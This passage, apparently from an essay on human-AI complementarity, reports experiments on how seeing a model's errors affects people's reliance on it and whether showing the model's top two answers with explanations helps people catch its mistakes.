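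The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after seeing errors on easy tasks and 25 after seeing errors on hard tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people respond mainly to the number of errors, they will rely more on a better model, even if its remaining errors are strange. The result also suggests that an explanation that exposes more mistakes may reduce use of the system.

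As models improve, they also make fewer mistakes that users can catch from their own knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with ordinary people on questions that ranged from factual knowledge to spotting deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Using the human answer whenever the model's confidence was low raised accuracy from 68.9% to just 69.3%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

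The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People had mostly adopted correct suggestions and did not become reliably better at catching errors. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

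None of these experiments deliberately gave people a fact that the model lacked. They therefore don't show whether a stronger model's explanation would help Reiter's doctor if it stated that the diagnosis assumes a normal temperature.
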